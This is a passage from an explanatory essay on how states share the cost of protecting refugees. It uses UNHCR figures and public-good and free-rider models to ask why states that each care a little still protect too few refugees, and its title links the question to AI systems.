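# Refugee burden-sharing among states, and what it suggests about many AI systems that each care a little about people

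## How are refugees protected today, and who bears the cost?

Refugee burden-sharing, which diplomats often call responsibility-sharing, is the help that states give towards protecting refugees on another state's territory. A state can give money, usually through UNHCR (the United Nations refugee agency, which is funded almost entirely by voluntary contributions), or take in some of the refugees itself. How much states help, and why, remains an open question in international relations. Most governments place some value on refugees being safe, but most would rather another government paid for their protection or took them in.

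The Convention on the Status of Refugees, a 1951 treaty, defines a refugee as a person who is outside the country of their nationality "owing to a well-founded fear of persecution" on grounds of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a social group. *International Cooperation in the Global Refugee Regime* (Betts 2008) describes refugees more plainly as people who flee their country because of human rights abuses or conflict.

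The plain version fits current practice better, because the Convention's list does not include war itself and states now protect many people without testing each one's fear of persecution. According to UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026), about 2.6 million people gained protection in 2025. About 737,000 received it through individual decisions, and 945,600 as members of a group that a state recognised as a whole. The other 930,200 received temporary protection, the status that many Ukrainians hold in Europe.

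All of these people have crossed an international border. Someone who flees from one province to another is an internally displaced person and legally remains the responsibility of their own government, however dangerous that government is.

Refugee protection means letting people who fled persecution or war stay in safety, meeting their basic needs, and respecting their basic rights. Betts also includes a lasting place in some state. Refugees may find that place by returning home once it is safe, by settling in the host country, or by resettlement, which means moving from the first country of refuge to another that agrees to admit them.

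### Asylum is a duty, burden-sharing a choice

Asylum is the protection a state gives to refugees who reach its own territory. Burden-sharing is what a state contributes to protecting refugees in other states. Betts explains the two separately because international law sets much stronger obligations on asylum than on burden-sharing.

Asylum rests on the principle of non-refoulement (from the French for driving back), which forbids states to return refugees to a country where they have a well-founded fear of persecution. Many lawyers argue that the principle has become customary international law, which would bind even states that never joined the Refugee Convention. But the Convention contains no clear or binding duty to help with refugees in other countries, and UNHCR can do little more than call a conference and ask states to contribute.

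If a family walks from Darfur, in western Sudan, into Chad, the Chadian government is not allowed to send them back, so it is responsible at first for their food, water and schooling. Canada or Japan may pay for some of that or resettle the family, but no rule requires either to help.

The rule on asylum is legally binding, but governments do not always obey it. About 1.9 million Afghan refugees went back to Afghanistan in 2025, nearly all from Iran and Pakistan, and according to UNHCR most of these returns were involuntary. Critics can still hold a government that expels refugees to this rule, but no comparable rule requires a government to pay for refugees in another country.

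Two terms from economics, public good and free-riding, describe what this does to incentives. A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one party's use does not reduce for others. Street lighting is the usual example. If one household on a dark lane pays for a lamp, its neighbours can walk home by the light too, so each household has a reason to wait for another to buy it. Enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it is called free-riding. If every household waits, the lane may stay dark, even though they all want it lit and could easily afford a lamp between them.

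Betts recounts how scholars have applied the same reasoning to refugees. When one state protects refugees, other states benefit too, so without binding arrangements for sharing the cost, each state is tempted to leave the job to the others. Non-refoulement removes that option, at least on paper, for the state where refugees arrive, but other states still have it.

### Where refugees live

UNHCR put the number of forcibly displaced people at 117.8 million at the end of 2025, or one person in seventy worldwide. Most of them, 68.7 million, were still inside their own countries. Another 9 million were asylum-seekers waiting for a decision, and 41.6 million were refugees. Some 6 million of those were Palestine refugees, for whom a separate UN agency, UNRWA, is responsible, which leaves 35.6 million under UNHCR's own mandate. (The parts add up to slightly more than the total because about 1.4 million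 people in Gaza are both Palestine refugees and internally displaced, and UNHCR counts them once.)

These seven countries hosted the largest numbers of the 35.6 million:

| Host country | Refugees, end of 2025 | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 2.8 million | Venezuelans |
| Germany | 2.7 million | Ukrainians, Syrians, Afghans |
| Türkiye | 2.4 million | Syrians |
| Uganda | 1.9 million | South Sudanese, Congolese |
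| Iran | 1.7 million | Afghans |
| Chad | 1.5 million | Sudanese |
| Pakistan | 1.3 million | Afghans |

Six of the seven border the country that most of their refugees fled. Germany is the exception.

The order of the list depends on who is counted and in which year. Colombia comes first only because UNHCR includes a category called "other people in need of international protection". Nearly all the refugees in Colombia are Venezuelans, and UNHCR lists just 417,000 Venezuelans worldwide as refugees in the strict sense, against 6 million in the wider category. Iran would have come first a year earlier, but the number of Afghans it hosted fell by 53 per cent during 2025, to 1.6 million, because of returns to Afghanistan. The global total also fell in 2025, by about 3 per cent, largely because people went back to Afghanistan, Syria and Sudan, often under pressure and to places that were still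 unsafe.

Worldwide, 65 per cent of refugees live in a country next to their own. According to UNHCR's *Key facts for countries hosting the world's refugees*, this share has ranged since 1990 from 63 per cent (in 2005) to 82 per cent (in 2015, when millions of Syrians had crossed into neighbouring states). The measure understates how close to home refugees stay, because it excludes people in nearby countries that don't border their own, such as Ukrainians in Germany. About 95 per cent of Ukrainian refugees are in Europe, and 97 per cent of Venezuelans have remained in Latin America or the Caribbean. Some neighbouring countries shelter refugees despite conflicts of their own. South Sudan, where fighting displaced more than 300,000 people in 2025, shelters 571,100 Sudanese, and Sudan, which is in a civil war, shelters 635,000 South Sudanese.

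### The ranking changes with the measure

Low- and middle-income countries host 68 per cent of refugees, but most of the world's people live in those countries too. The imbalance appears when hosting is compared with national income. The table uses UNHCR's shares for each World Bank income group, and the last column divides the second by the first.

| Income group | Share of world GDP | Share of refugees | Ratio |
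|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3% | 18% | about 60 |
| Lower-middle | 7% | 17% | 2.4 |
| Upper-middle | 28% | 33% | 1.2 |
| High | 64% | 29% | 0.45 |

Countries without an income classification, notably Ethiopia and Venezuela, host the remaining 3 per cent. Relative to the size of their economies, low-income countries host more than a hundred times as many refugees as high-income ones. The pattern is similar for the 44 states on the UN's list of Least Developed Countries, which produce 1.4 per cent of world GDP and host 26 per cent of refugees.

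The low-income group hosted 51 per cent of refugees in 1990. UNHCR attributes most of the fall since then to large hosts such as Pakistan growing richer and passing into a higher income group, so the fall is weak evidence that the burden has moved to richer countries. High-income countries have taken on a larger share, though, mainly because European countries took in Ukrainians after 2022. Their share is now at the top of its range since 1990, which runs from 17 to 29 per cent.

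All these figures also count people, not money. A refugee in Germany has access to a rich country's public services and probably costs the German treasury far more than a refugee in Chad costs the Chadian one. Rich hosts would rank higher by government spending, but partly because many refugees in poor countries receive so little.

Ranking host countries by refugees per resident produces yet another order. UNHCR names Lebanon as the largest host per head, but the proportion depends on the count. Of Lebanon's population of about 5.8 million, the 532,400 Syrians registered with UNHCR are roughly one in eleven, while the 1.12 million Syrians the Lebanese government estimates are nearly one in five. Including Palestine refugees puts Jordan ahead, at one in four compared with one in eight for Lebanon, according to UNHCR. The figure for Lebanon seems to leave out unregistered Syrians. With the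 government's estimate, it would also be close to one in four.

Refugee numbers relative to population vary widely among richer countries. Voronoi's chart *Countries differ sharply in how many refugees they host* shows that in 2023 Germany had 31 refugees per 1,000 residents, Poland 25, the Netherlands 13, France 10 and the United States 1.2. The world average at the end of 2025 was about 4.3. Chad, a far poorer country of roughly 20 million people, has more than 70, over twice Germany's rate.

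Counting arrivals over a period, rather than the people present on a given day, adds countries that the other lists leave out. In the Norwegian Refugee Council's *These 10 countries receive the most refugees*, which covers 2013 to 2022, the Caribbean island of Curaçao came third, with arrivals (mostly Venezuelans) equal to 14.2 per cent of its population, and the Pacific island of Nauru came fourth, with 9.1 per cent. In its list for 2014 to 2023, the Council placed Lebanon only sixth, at 8.7 per cent, even though an estimated 1.2 million Syrians had entered after 2011. Presumably many of them arrived before 2014.

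None of these rankings accounts for how long refugees stay, which affects the cost a good deal. Seventy per cent of refugees are in what UNHCR calls protracted situations, in which a group has been in exile for five years or more with no immediate prospect of a solution. UNHCR's registration records for Eastern and Southern Africa over 25 years show a median stay of just under 16 years. Host countries there have to plan for children who will spend all their school years as refugees, and help offered for one budget year covers a small part of that.

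### Concern without much sharing

Resettlement is the easiest form of burden-sharing to count. UNHCR estimated that 2.9 million refugees needed it in 2025, but only about 81,800, less than 3%, arrived in a new country through resettlement or private sponsorship. That was less than half the 188,800 who arrived in 2024, and even that number, the highest in at least four decades, met only a small part of the need. Four states took nearly nine in ten of the 2025 arrivals: Canada (38,800), Australia (18,800), the United States (11,500) and France (3,100). UNHCR is also short of money. It has about $3 billion of the $8.5 billion it needs for 2026, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (*UNHCR received just $3 billion of $8.5 billion it needs this year*, 2026). UNHCR's head, Barham Salih, told its executive committee that countries which have hosted refugees for decades are frustrated at the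 lack of solidarity.

Yet few governments say they are indifferent to refugees. States drew up the Convention and keep UNHCR running. In 2018 they adopted the Global Compact on Refugees, a non-binding agreement that calls for more burden-sharing, and they have since made pledges at successive Global Refugee Forums. The pledges probably reflect some real concern, since Canada admits tens of thousands of refugees whom no rule obliges it to take, and Germany hosts 2.7 million. But the concern seems weaker than the pledges imply, because 2.9 million people are competing for 81,800 resettlement places. Any account of how much states care also has to explain why Uganda and Chad, with a tiny fraction of rich countries' resources, together shelter 3.4 million refugees, more than any single rich country does.

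## Why would states that all care a little still protect too few refugees?

In *Burden-sharing during refugee emergencies* (1998), the political scientist Astri Suhrke made the best-known case that free-riding causes the shortfall. She asked why governments had shared the costs of defence and environmental policy with some success but had achieved much less for refugees. *Refugee Protection as a Public Good* (2024), a review of later research, treats her answer as the field's foundational model.

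### Everyone benefits and the host pays

Suhrke named two benefits that other countries get when one country takes in refugees. One is order. People who flee a war and find nowhere safe to live may rejoin the fighting or carry it into a neighboring country, so a host that shelters them lowers that risk for other states as well as for itself. The other is humanitarian, because a government that wants refugees to be safe benefits whichever country they live in.

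Both benefits are public goods. If Türkiye shelters a Syrian family, the Danish government can be glad that the family is safe, but Türkiye has to deal with the rent, the school places and any local resentment.

According to Betts, Suhrke compared this situation to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game theory model in which each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The matrix below illustrates this with invented numbers. States A and B can each admit one group of refugees from a crowded camp in a third country. A host loses 6 by admitting a group, and each group's safety is worth 4 to A and 4 to B. The first number in each cell is A's net gain, and the second is B's.

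| | B admits a group | B admits nobody |
|---|---|---|
| **A admits a group** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **A admits nobody** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B admits a group, A gains 2 by doing the same and 4 by admitting nobody. If B admits nobody, A loses 2 by admitting a group and gets 0 by admitting nobody. Admitting nobody is better for A by 2 in both cases, and the same is true for B. So neither admits anyone and both get 0, although each would have gained 2 if both had admitted a group.

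Both states in this example care about refugees, and each gains 4 from every group that reaches safety. But protecting a group costs 6, so neither state gains by doing it alone, even though the group's safety is worth 8 to the two together. Suhrke saw one solution, which was for a state as powerful as the United States to pay the cost for its own reasons.

Distant states may gain little in the way of order, and Suhrke had raised this doubt herself. Two years earlier, in *Responsibility Sharing* (1996), Suhrke and Hans had cited the war in the former Yugoslavia and the genocide in Rwanda as evidence that most states can easily insulate themselves from violence elsewhere. They also thought that legal duties and humanitarian concern alone rarely persuade states to admit refugees, unless the numbers are small. On that view, a state far from the conflict gains little beyond the humanitarian benefit,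 and it will contribute only a small amount for that.

### Where the idea came from

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share a goal will often fail to pursue it, even when they all know they share it. When a group is very large and each member gets a tiny part of the total benefit, usually no member has a reason to contribute. Olson used this to explain why states levy taxes and trade unions insist on compulsory membership.

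Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, extended the argument to groups of states, with NATO as the main case. An army that deters an attack on one ally also deters attacks on the others, so defence within an alliance is a public good. Each ally keeps adding forces until one more unit is worth no more to it than that unit costs. If c is the cost of a unit and v₁, v₂ and so on are what the last unit is worth to each ally, the allies that contribute stop at

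v₁ = c, v₂ = c, and so on.

For the alliance as a whole, it would pay to continue until

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ = c.

Each ally considers only its own benefit when deciding how much defence to buy, so each buys too little. The allies that value defence most also pay more than their share. Olson and Zeckhauser imagined a large country, Big Atlantis, allied with a smaller one, Little Atlantis. In the simplest version of their model, Big Atlantis buys as much defence as it wants, which is already more than Little Atlantis would buy alone, so Little Atlantis buys none.

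They checked this against the defence budgets of 14 NATO members in 1964. Larger economies did tend to spend a larger share of their income, from 9.0 per cent in the United States to 1.7 per cent in Luxembourg. The rank correlation between size of economy and share spent was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Portugal, the second-smallest economy, spent 7.7 per cent, the second-highest share. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and Olson and Zeckhauser cited that war as a case of military spending for a purely national purpose.

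The pattern reversed for NATO's common depots and pipelines, where members had agreed to pay fixed percentages of every bill. Smaller economies paid a larger share of their income for these facilities (a correlation of −0.54). Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that incentives explained the difference and that moral appeals to the smaller allies were pointless. The comparison is imperfect because the facilities stood in continental Europe and eventually passed to the host countries, which were mostly smaller members.

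Unlike in NATO, smaller states carried the disproportionate burdens of refugee protection among the 15 rich countries that Thielemann's *Burden Sharing* (2006) compared between 1994 and 2002. Much of his measure counts people who arrived unasked and received some form of protection, so it is a poor test of a theory about voluntary giving. But large states didn't do the most in resettlement either, which states choose freely. Australia resettled 0.55 refugees a year per 1,000 residents, Canada 0.36, Norway 0.34 and the United States 0.28, while Britain and Japan resettled about 0.001 each.

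Olson and Zeckhauser could reply that their theory concerns how much a state values the common good, for whatever reason, and that size is only a rough guide to this. Perhaps Norwegians care more. That would save the theory but weaken it, because if we infer how much a state cares from what it contributes, we can't then use that to explain the contribution.

### Ten states and one refugee

States can together value a person's safety at more than protection costs and still leave that person unprotected. For example, ten states might each value one person's safety at 1,000, when protecting that person costs 6,000. A state that acted alone would be worse off by 5,000, so none does. But together they value the person's safety at 10,000. If each paid 600, the person would be safe and every state would be better off by 400.

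Adding more states of the same kind doesn't change the outcome. A hundred of them would together value the person's safety at 100,000, more than sixteen times the cost, but each would still lose 5,000 by acting alone.

Now suppose one of the ten states values the person's safety at 7,000. It pays the 6,000 cost and comes out 1,000 ahead, and the other nine benefit without paying. Olson called a group like this "privileged" because one member gains enough to provide the good alone. That state would still pay if the other nine were indifferent, even though the group's combined concern would then be only 7,000. The person is better off with one state that cares a good deal than with ten, or a hundred, that each care a little.

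The ten states could sign an agreement to share the cost. That might be easy for a single refugee. If payments fall due only once all ten have signed, a state that refuses ends the agreement and loses its own net gain of 400, so each has good reason to sign. But refugees usually come in large numbers, and then one missing payment only somewhat reduces how many people are protected. Suppose there are a thousand refugees and each state is due to pay 600,000. If one state withholds its payment, the other nine can still protect 900 people. The state that withheld gets a benefit worth 900,000 without paying, compared with a net gain of 400,000 if it had paid. All ten states have the same incentive, so an agreement needs a way to make members pay or to make each payment depend on the others.

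### A hundred states that can each give something

The states in that example either protected someone or did not. Real governments choose how many people to protect, and the first few thousand places presumably matter more to them than the last few thousand. A second example allows for this.

There are n equal states, each with wealth w, which it divides between its own spending and a contribution g to protecting refugees. One unit of wealth buys one unit of protection, and G is the total that all the states provide. Each state tries to make the following as large as possible:

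ln(own spending) + a ln(total protection).

The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The number a measures how much the state cares. If a = 0.01, the concern is mild: the state values a 1 per cent rise in total protection as much as a 0.01 per cent rise in its own spending.

Contributing a little more costs the state 1/(w − g) per unit in lost spending and brings it a/G in extra protection. It stops where these are equal, which gives

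G = a(w − g).

Since the states are equal, each contributes G/n. Putting that in place of g and solving for G gives the total when each state decides for itself:

G = naw/(n + a).

If the states decided jointly, they would count what an extra unit of protection is worth to all of them, na/G instead of a/G. The same steps then give

G = naw/(1 + a).

The two formulas differ only in the denominator, but they give very different totals. Here are the totals for w = 100 and a = 0.01.

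| Number of states | Total if each decides for itself | Total if they decide jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 9.90 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 99.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 990 |

If one unit is a billion dollars, a single state would spend $990 million on refugees. A hundred such states, with a hundred times the wealth, would together spend $1 billion. By their own standards they should spend $99 billion, about 1 per cent of their wealth. Each state would find that as good as a 3.7 per cent rise in spending on itself with refugee protection left at $1 billion.

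Adding states barely raises total protection, because each state considers how much already exists and contributes almost nothing when the total is near 1. The total can never exceed aw, which is 1 here, however many states join. Doubling a, the strength of concern, in every state would double the total. In a theoretical study of cooperation among countries, Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) likewise describe the shortfall as particularly serious in large economies.

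The shares in this example are equal only because the states are nearly identical. A state with wealth of 99.98 instead of 100 would contribute nothing, because the others would already provide more protection than it was willing to pay for. If one of the hundred states had a concern of 0.1, ten times the usual strength, it would pay for everything. It would contribute 9.09, and the other 99 stop wanting to add anything once the total reaches 1. A state with ordinary concern and ten times the wealth would also pay alone, contributing 9.90.

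In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) used a model of charitable giving to prove that as the economy grows, the fraction of people who contribute shrinks towards zero. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review by Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), states the result as only the richest contributing. Andreoni took his result as a sign that something was wrong with the model, since many ordinary people do give to charity. It looks more plausible for refugees, because four countries took nearly nine in ten of those resettled in 2025.

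### What happens when one contributor stops

The same model yields a prediction about withdrawal. Suppose one of the n equal states stops contributing and spends the money on itself. Total protection falls, so protection becomes more valuable to the remaining states, and they raise their contributions. They stop at the total for n − 1 states, which is (n − 1)aw/(n − 1 + a). The state that left had been giving aw/(n + a). Comparing the fall in the total with that contribution shows what share of it nobody replaces:

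a/(n − 1 + a).

With a hundred states and a = 0.01, the others replace all but about 0.01 per cent of what a departing state had given. They replace less when concern is stronger. If a were 1, so that each state cared as much about protection as about its own spending, and one of ten contributors left, the other nine would replace 90 per cent of its contribution. One contributor's exit does little harm here, and a new contributor's arrival does little good, because the other states adjust their contributions and the total stays near the same low level.

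Economists first met this property as a puzzle about the distribution of income. In 1983 Warr, in *Private provision of a public good, independent of income distribution*, showed that moving income between contributors leaves the amount of a public good unchanged. In the example above, the rule G = a(w − g) means that every contributor ends up with own spending of G/a, however rich it was at the start. Adding up all the contributors' spending and contributions gives their combined wealth, W = nG/a + G, and therefore

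G = aW/(n + a).

Only combined wealth appears in the formula. If 0.005 of wealth moves from one state to another, the loser contributes 0.005 less, the gainer contributes 0.005 more, and the total protection for refugees stays the same. Warr showed this without assuming that everyone has the same tastes.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, extended this into a general theory. They showed that under weak assumptions the model has exactly one equilibrium, a set of contributions in which nobody would want to change their own, given what the others give. Small transfers among contributors leave the total unchanged, but larger ones can change it by making some contributors stop giving.

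The theory implies that small compulsory levies would not raise protection. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, list among its results that a fixed tax on contributors, spent on the public good, completely crowds out voluntary giving. If an international body took 0.005 from each of the hundred states, each would cut its voluntary contribution of 0.01 by the same amount. A levy adds to the total only if it exceeds what states already give. A levy of 0.99 per state would bring the total to 99.

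This applies when the state that stops is one contributor among many. Suppose instead that it is the state with ten times the usual concern, which had been paying 9.09 by itself. The other 99 would begin to contribute, but only until the total reached about 1, so nearly 90 per cent of the protection would disappear. A large donor's withdrawal can therefore serve as a test, provided we know whether the donor was one of many or was paying most of the cost.

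### What the argument assumes

Olson and Zeckhauser measured the shortfall against what states themselves want, so "too few" in these models means fewer than states want to protect, and that number may be modest. UNHCR's estimate that 2.9 million refugees needed resettlement in 2025 is based on refugees' needs instead. If governments care very little, they might leave most of those people where they are even with perfect cooperation, and free-riding would explain only part of the gap. Separating the two causes would require knowing how much governments would contribute if every other government contributed too, which they seldom have a reason to reveal.

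The models also treat the states as equals that choose once and at the same time. Governments deal with each other year after year, and one that free-rides may find the others less willing to help it later. Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that such threats matter much in alliances, because a country that values the common good harms itself by withholding its contribution. Likewise, a government that cares about refugees would have to punish free-riders by leaving refugees unprotected. Betts objects that states may be equals within a region but not worldwide, since poorer states tend to be closer to the conflicts and have less control over their borders.

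The most important assumption is that each state cares only about its own spending and the total amount of protection, not about who provides it. If Canada is just as content when Australia takes a refugee as when Canada does, Canada will cut back when Australia does more. A government that also gets something from its own contribution, such as prestige or the approval of its voters, has a reason to keep contributing regardless of what other states do.

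Even a weak motive of this kind changes the predictions a lot. Suppose each of the hundred states in the second illustration also values its own contribution, a tenth as strongly as it values the total. (In symbols, this adds 0.001 ln(own contribution) to what it tries to maximise.) The total rises from 1 to 11. Adding another hundred states now raises it to 21, so newcomers do help. If one state stops contributing, the others replace only 9 per cent of what it gave, whereas before they replaced almost all of it.

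Research on charity suggests that motives like this are common. Andreoni showed that if people get a "warm glow" from the act of giving, government contributions only partly displace private ones. Chung's *Differentiated Public Goods* (2024) lists three facts that economists have struggled for thirty years to fit to the standard model: many people give, they give a lot, and government spending does not displace their gifts dollar for dollar. Chung explains these facts without a warm glow, by proposing that people care about different public goods. The same may apply to refugees. If one government cares chiefly about Ukrainians and another about Venezuelans, neither can rely on the other to protect the group it favours.

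## Do states protect refugees out of concern, or for other benefits?

The free-rider explanation assumes that governments care at least a little about refugees' safety. But a government might shelter refugees because it needs workers, wants a good reputation abroad or hopes to keep a border quiet. If governments protect refugees almost entirely for those reasons, we can learn little from the shortage of protection about what weak concern for other people can achieve.

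### More than one benefit at a time

Suhrke's model counts only the benefits of protection that all states share. In 2003 Betts objected that a state which protects refugees also gets benefits that other states do not, such as prestige and greater security. *Refugee Protection as a Public Good* describes his alternative, the joint-product model, as the new standard in the field. A joint product, or impure public good, is an activity that yields both a public benefit and private benefits to the provider. "Private" here means that the benefit stays with one state, even if everybody in that state enjoys it.

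The idea that states act for other benefits came from research on alliances. Thielemann and Dewan's *Why States Don't Defect* gives the example of an ally that arms partly to keep control of its colonies, as Portugal did in Angola. That ally still has this reason to arm even if other allies free-ride.

Suppose again that a state values one refugee's safety at 1,000 and that protection costs 6,000. Concern alone would leave it 5,000 worse off. If hosting also brings it 5,500 in private benefits, it comes out 500 ahead and admits the refugee. In general, a state acts when

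v + b > c,

where v is the value it puts on the refugee's safety, b is its private benefit and c is the cost. A state with the same b and no concern at all would be 500 short and would refuse. So weak concern can decide the matter, but only where private benefits already come close to covering the cost.

A state's motives are hard to infer from its behaviour. A state with concern v = 1,000 and private benefits b = 5,500 admits the refugee, and so does an indifferent state with b = 6,500. Researchers can check whether states with larger private benefits contribute more. If they do, private benefits matter, but v could still be well above zero.

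Lutz, Stünzi and Manser-Egli (2021), in *Responsibility-sharing in refugee protection*, point out that private motives in a few countries can achieve a lot because each refugee needs protection from only one state. They contrast this with climate change, where the result depends on what all states do together. But sheltering all refugees still depends on how much the willing states do in total.

### Four kinds of benefit

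*Refugee Protection as a Public Good* sorts the benefits into legitimacy, security, reputation and development.

Legitimacy is the most public of the four benefits. In the modern state system, each government rules its own territory and is supposed to protect the rights of the people in it. Refugees are people this system has failed, and a state that takes them in repairs some of the damage. All states benefit, because they all draw their authority from the same system. Support for this argument comes mainly from political philosophers, who explain why states ought to value protection. It is much harder to believe that a government has ever admitted a family to shore up the state system, since one family makes no visible difference to it.

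Protecting refugees also provides security as a public good, but mostly within a region. Refugees who find protection in the first safe country have less reason to pay smugglers and move on, and a country that gets help with large arrivals is less likely to become unstable. The review gives Macedonia and Tanzania as examples of states at risk of being overburdened. The statistical evidence it cites mostly concerns the dangers of hosting. Some studies link refugee populations with a higher likelihood of civil conflict and of right-wing terrorism, while findings on irregular arrivals and terrorist attacks are mixed. These results suggest that hosting can be risky, but the public-good argument also needs an estimate of how much safer protection makes neighbouring countries.

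A state that protects refugees can gain a better reputation for itself. Uganda and Zambia have improved their standing abroad through generous asylum policies, despite having autocratic governments. Scholars have traced West Germany's liberal asylum rules partly to its desire to restore its reputation after the war. During the Cold War, Western governments welcomed people who fled communist countries because each arrival discredited the communist side.

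Development benefits also go mainly to the host. Refugees add to the workforce, and governments ran the large resettlement programmes after the Second World War partly to recruit labour. Some poorer hosts receive aid because they shelter refugees. There is decent evidence for these gains, but it is less clear that governments protect refugees to obtain them. If hosting reliably made a country richer, governments would compete for refugees, and few do.

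This list leaves out simple concern for refugees, which is one of Suhrke's two shared benefits. Some earlier writers used the label "altruistic benefit" for what the review calls reputation, but concern and the desire for a good reputation have different consequences. A government that only wants refugees to be safe can let another country take them, but one that wants credit for helping gets none that way. The free-riding Suhrke described therefore depends on governments having some concern for refugees, or at least some other shared benefit.

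### Who pays for refugees abroad

Funding for refugees in other countries is good evidence of states' motives because no rule obliges states to give it. Roper and Barria (2010), in *Burden Sharing in the Funding of the UNHCR*, studied state contributions to the agency. Some states give nothing, and those that give may differ from the rest in ways that also affect the amount, so Roper and Barria used a Heckman selection model, which estimates whether a state gives and then, accounting for that choice, how much. They found that refugee protection offers donors several private benefits and concluded that it is best understood as an impure public good. They added that these benefits do not necessarily bring protection up to the optimal level.

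However, much aid for refugees never passes through UNHCR, and many donors prefer to give to a particular crisis. *Why do states contribute to the global refugee governance* (Fujibayashi, 2022) raised this objection and examined the UN's funding plans for the Syrian crisis instead. The data cover 187 UN members from 2012 to 2020, leaving out Syria and the five neighbouring countries that the plans supported. Of these states, 56 gave money in at least one year.

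Fujibayashi tested whether a state that receives many Syrians gives more, in the hope of reducing further arrivals, or less, because it is already paying for refugees at home. The main measure was the number of Syrian refugees and asylum-seekers per 10,000 residents in the previous year.

Across all donors, the number of Syrians a state hosted had no clear effect on how much aid it gave. When Fujibayashi let the effect vary with distance from Syria, states more than about 3,450 km away gave more aid if they hosted more Syrians. States within about 1,550 km gave less if they hosted more, and between those distances the number of Syrians made almost no difference. For a state 8,100 km away, the model predicts that annual aid rises from $5.7 million to $121 million as the Syrian population goes from zero to the highest level in the data. For a state 1,100 km away, it falls from $2.8 million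 to $0.5 million. The $121 million is probably an extrapolation, since few Syrians reached countries that far away.

The 2024 review reports that states which received more Syrians gave more, but it leaves out the condition about distance. That condition matters a good deal for Europe, because Berlin, Stockholm and Paris are all between 2,800 and 3,300 km from Damascus. At that distance, the estimated effect of receiving more Syrians on the amount given is close to zero, so the finding says little about Germany, Sweden and France.

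Fujibayashi interprets the pattern among distant donors as an attempt to limit immigration, which would be a private benefit. This is plausible, but people who have Syrian neighbours or colleagues might also come to care more about the Syrians still in Jordan and Lebanon, and press their government to help. Such a change in concern could explain the result, though a fixed difference in generosity between countries can't, because the result holds when each donor is compared only with itself over time.

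Other results in the study also point towards self-interest. Donors that sent a larger share of their exports to the Middle East and North Africa gave larger sums. The number of human-rights and refugee treaties a state had ratified, used as a measure of moral commitment, had no statistically significant effect. Fujibayashi warns that ratifying a treaty is poor evidence of altruism, so we can learn little about concern from the null result. The 1981 and 1984 conferences on refugees in Africa, which Betts studied, may be better evidence against relying on concern, because appeals to donors' altruism largely failed there.

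### Refugees from rival states

Recent studies by Abdelaaty, Chu, and Jackson and Atkinson find that states are more likely to admit refugees from a rival state. *Refugee Protection as a Public Good* treats this as evidence for the reputation benefit, because admitting people who fled a rival embarrasses the rival's government.

A government could be sincerely concerned about persecution and still favour refugees from rival countries. Its officials may find it easier to believe that a rival persecutes its citizens than that an ally does. Granting asylum to someone from an allied country also implies an accusation, which could damage relations. Whether or not the concern is sincere, two people in equal danger have different chances of protection if one comes from a rival country and the other from an ally.

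The end of the Cold War gives a rough test, since it removed most of the propaganda value of refugees from communist countries. Western sympathy for refugees declined afterwards, and by the early 1990s most Western states were tightening their rules on entry. The joint-product model predicts this when b falls. The timing isn't conclusive, because more of the people seeking entry by then came from poor countries, which could also explain the change.

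Private interests can also work against refugees. During the Kosovo war, Greece admitted far fewer refugees than its location would suggest. Thielemann and Dewan attribute this to Greek sensitivities about the country's Macedonian minority. So b in the formula can be negative, and a small v will then rarely be enough.

### Does each state do a different job?

Thielemann and Dewan argued in 2006 that a country that hosts few refugees may be contributing in another way. They built on work by the political scientist Mark Boyer, who in 1989 applied the theory of comparative advantage to public goods. Boyer suggested that states specialise in what they do relatively well, and pointed out that countries that spent heavily on defence tended to spend less on foreign aid. Thielemann and Dewan proposed a similar division for refugees, in which some states send peacekeepers, which may prevent people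 from having to flee, and others take in people who have fled.

For peacekeeping, they relied on an earlier study by Shimizu and Sandler, which found some evidence that large countries carried a disproportionate share between 1994 and 2000. For hosting, they used figures for 15 rich countries from 1994 to 2002. Thielemann also found in these figures that smaller states carried more than their share. They multiplied each country's asylum applications per 1,000 residents by the share of applicants it allowed to stay, then added resettled refugees. The table shows annual averages for nine of the 15 countries, ordered from largest overall contribution to smallest.

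| Country | Applications per 1,000 residents | Share allowed to stay | People protected per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2.2 | 63% | 1.40 |
| Switzerland | 3.5 | 39% | 1.38 |
| Denmark | 1.6 | 62% | 1.18 |
| Canada | 1.0 | 60% | 0.96 |
| United States | 0.3 | 30% | 0.37 |
| United Kingdom | 1.0 | 36% | 0.36 |
| Germany | 1.2 | 16% | 0.19 |
| France | 0.5 | 18% | 0.09 |
| Japan | 0.0 | 14% | 0.001 |

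Across all 15 countries, the rank correlation between national income and people protected is about −0.71, whereas the correlation between size and effort in NATO defence budgets in 1964 was positive. Small countries were therefore not free-riding on large ones in protecting refugees. Governments have sometimes argued that one kind of contribution can substitute for another. In 1995, at British and French urging, the EU adopted a non-binding resolution recognising that a state's part in peacekeeping could count in place of admitting displaced people.

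The case for specialisation is still weak, because Thielemann and Dewan give no peacekeeping figures for the countries in their table. They show that small states host more refugees, then cite a study of a different group of countries in which large states do more peacekeeping. To show that states trade one job for the other, they would need to find that the countries that host few refugees send many peacekeepers. Japan, Spain and Italy were at the bottom of the hosting list, and the data don't show that they made up for it elsewhere. Thielemann and Dewan also concede that anyone who compares enough policy areas will find some in which contributions offset each other.

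The result also depends on the measure. In the same data, the United States protected roughly 99,000 people a year and the Netherlands about 22,000. Germany received more applications than any other country in the data, around 101,000 a year, but ranks low because it accepted so few of them. Acceptance rates partly reflect who applies, so a low rate doesn't always mean a government is harsh.

The most serious gap is that none of the 15 states is a frontline state. Chad hosts so many refugees because it borders Darfur, which is hard to describe as a specialism. Rich countries could also divide the labour fairly and still all do too little. Some of the differences between them may reflect differences in concern, since Thielemann found in 2003 that states with stronger norms of solidarity were more willing to receive refugees.

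### What voters would accept

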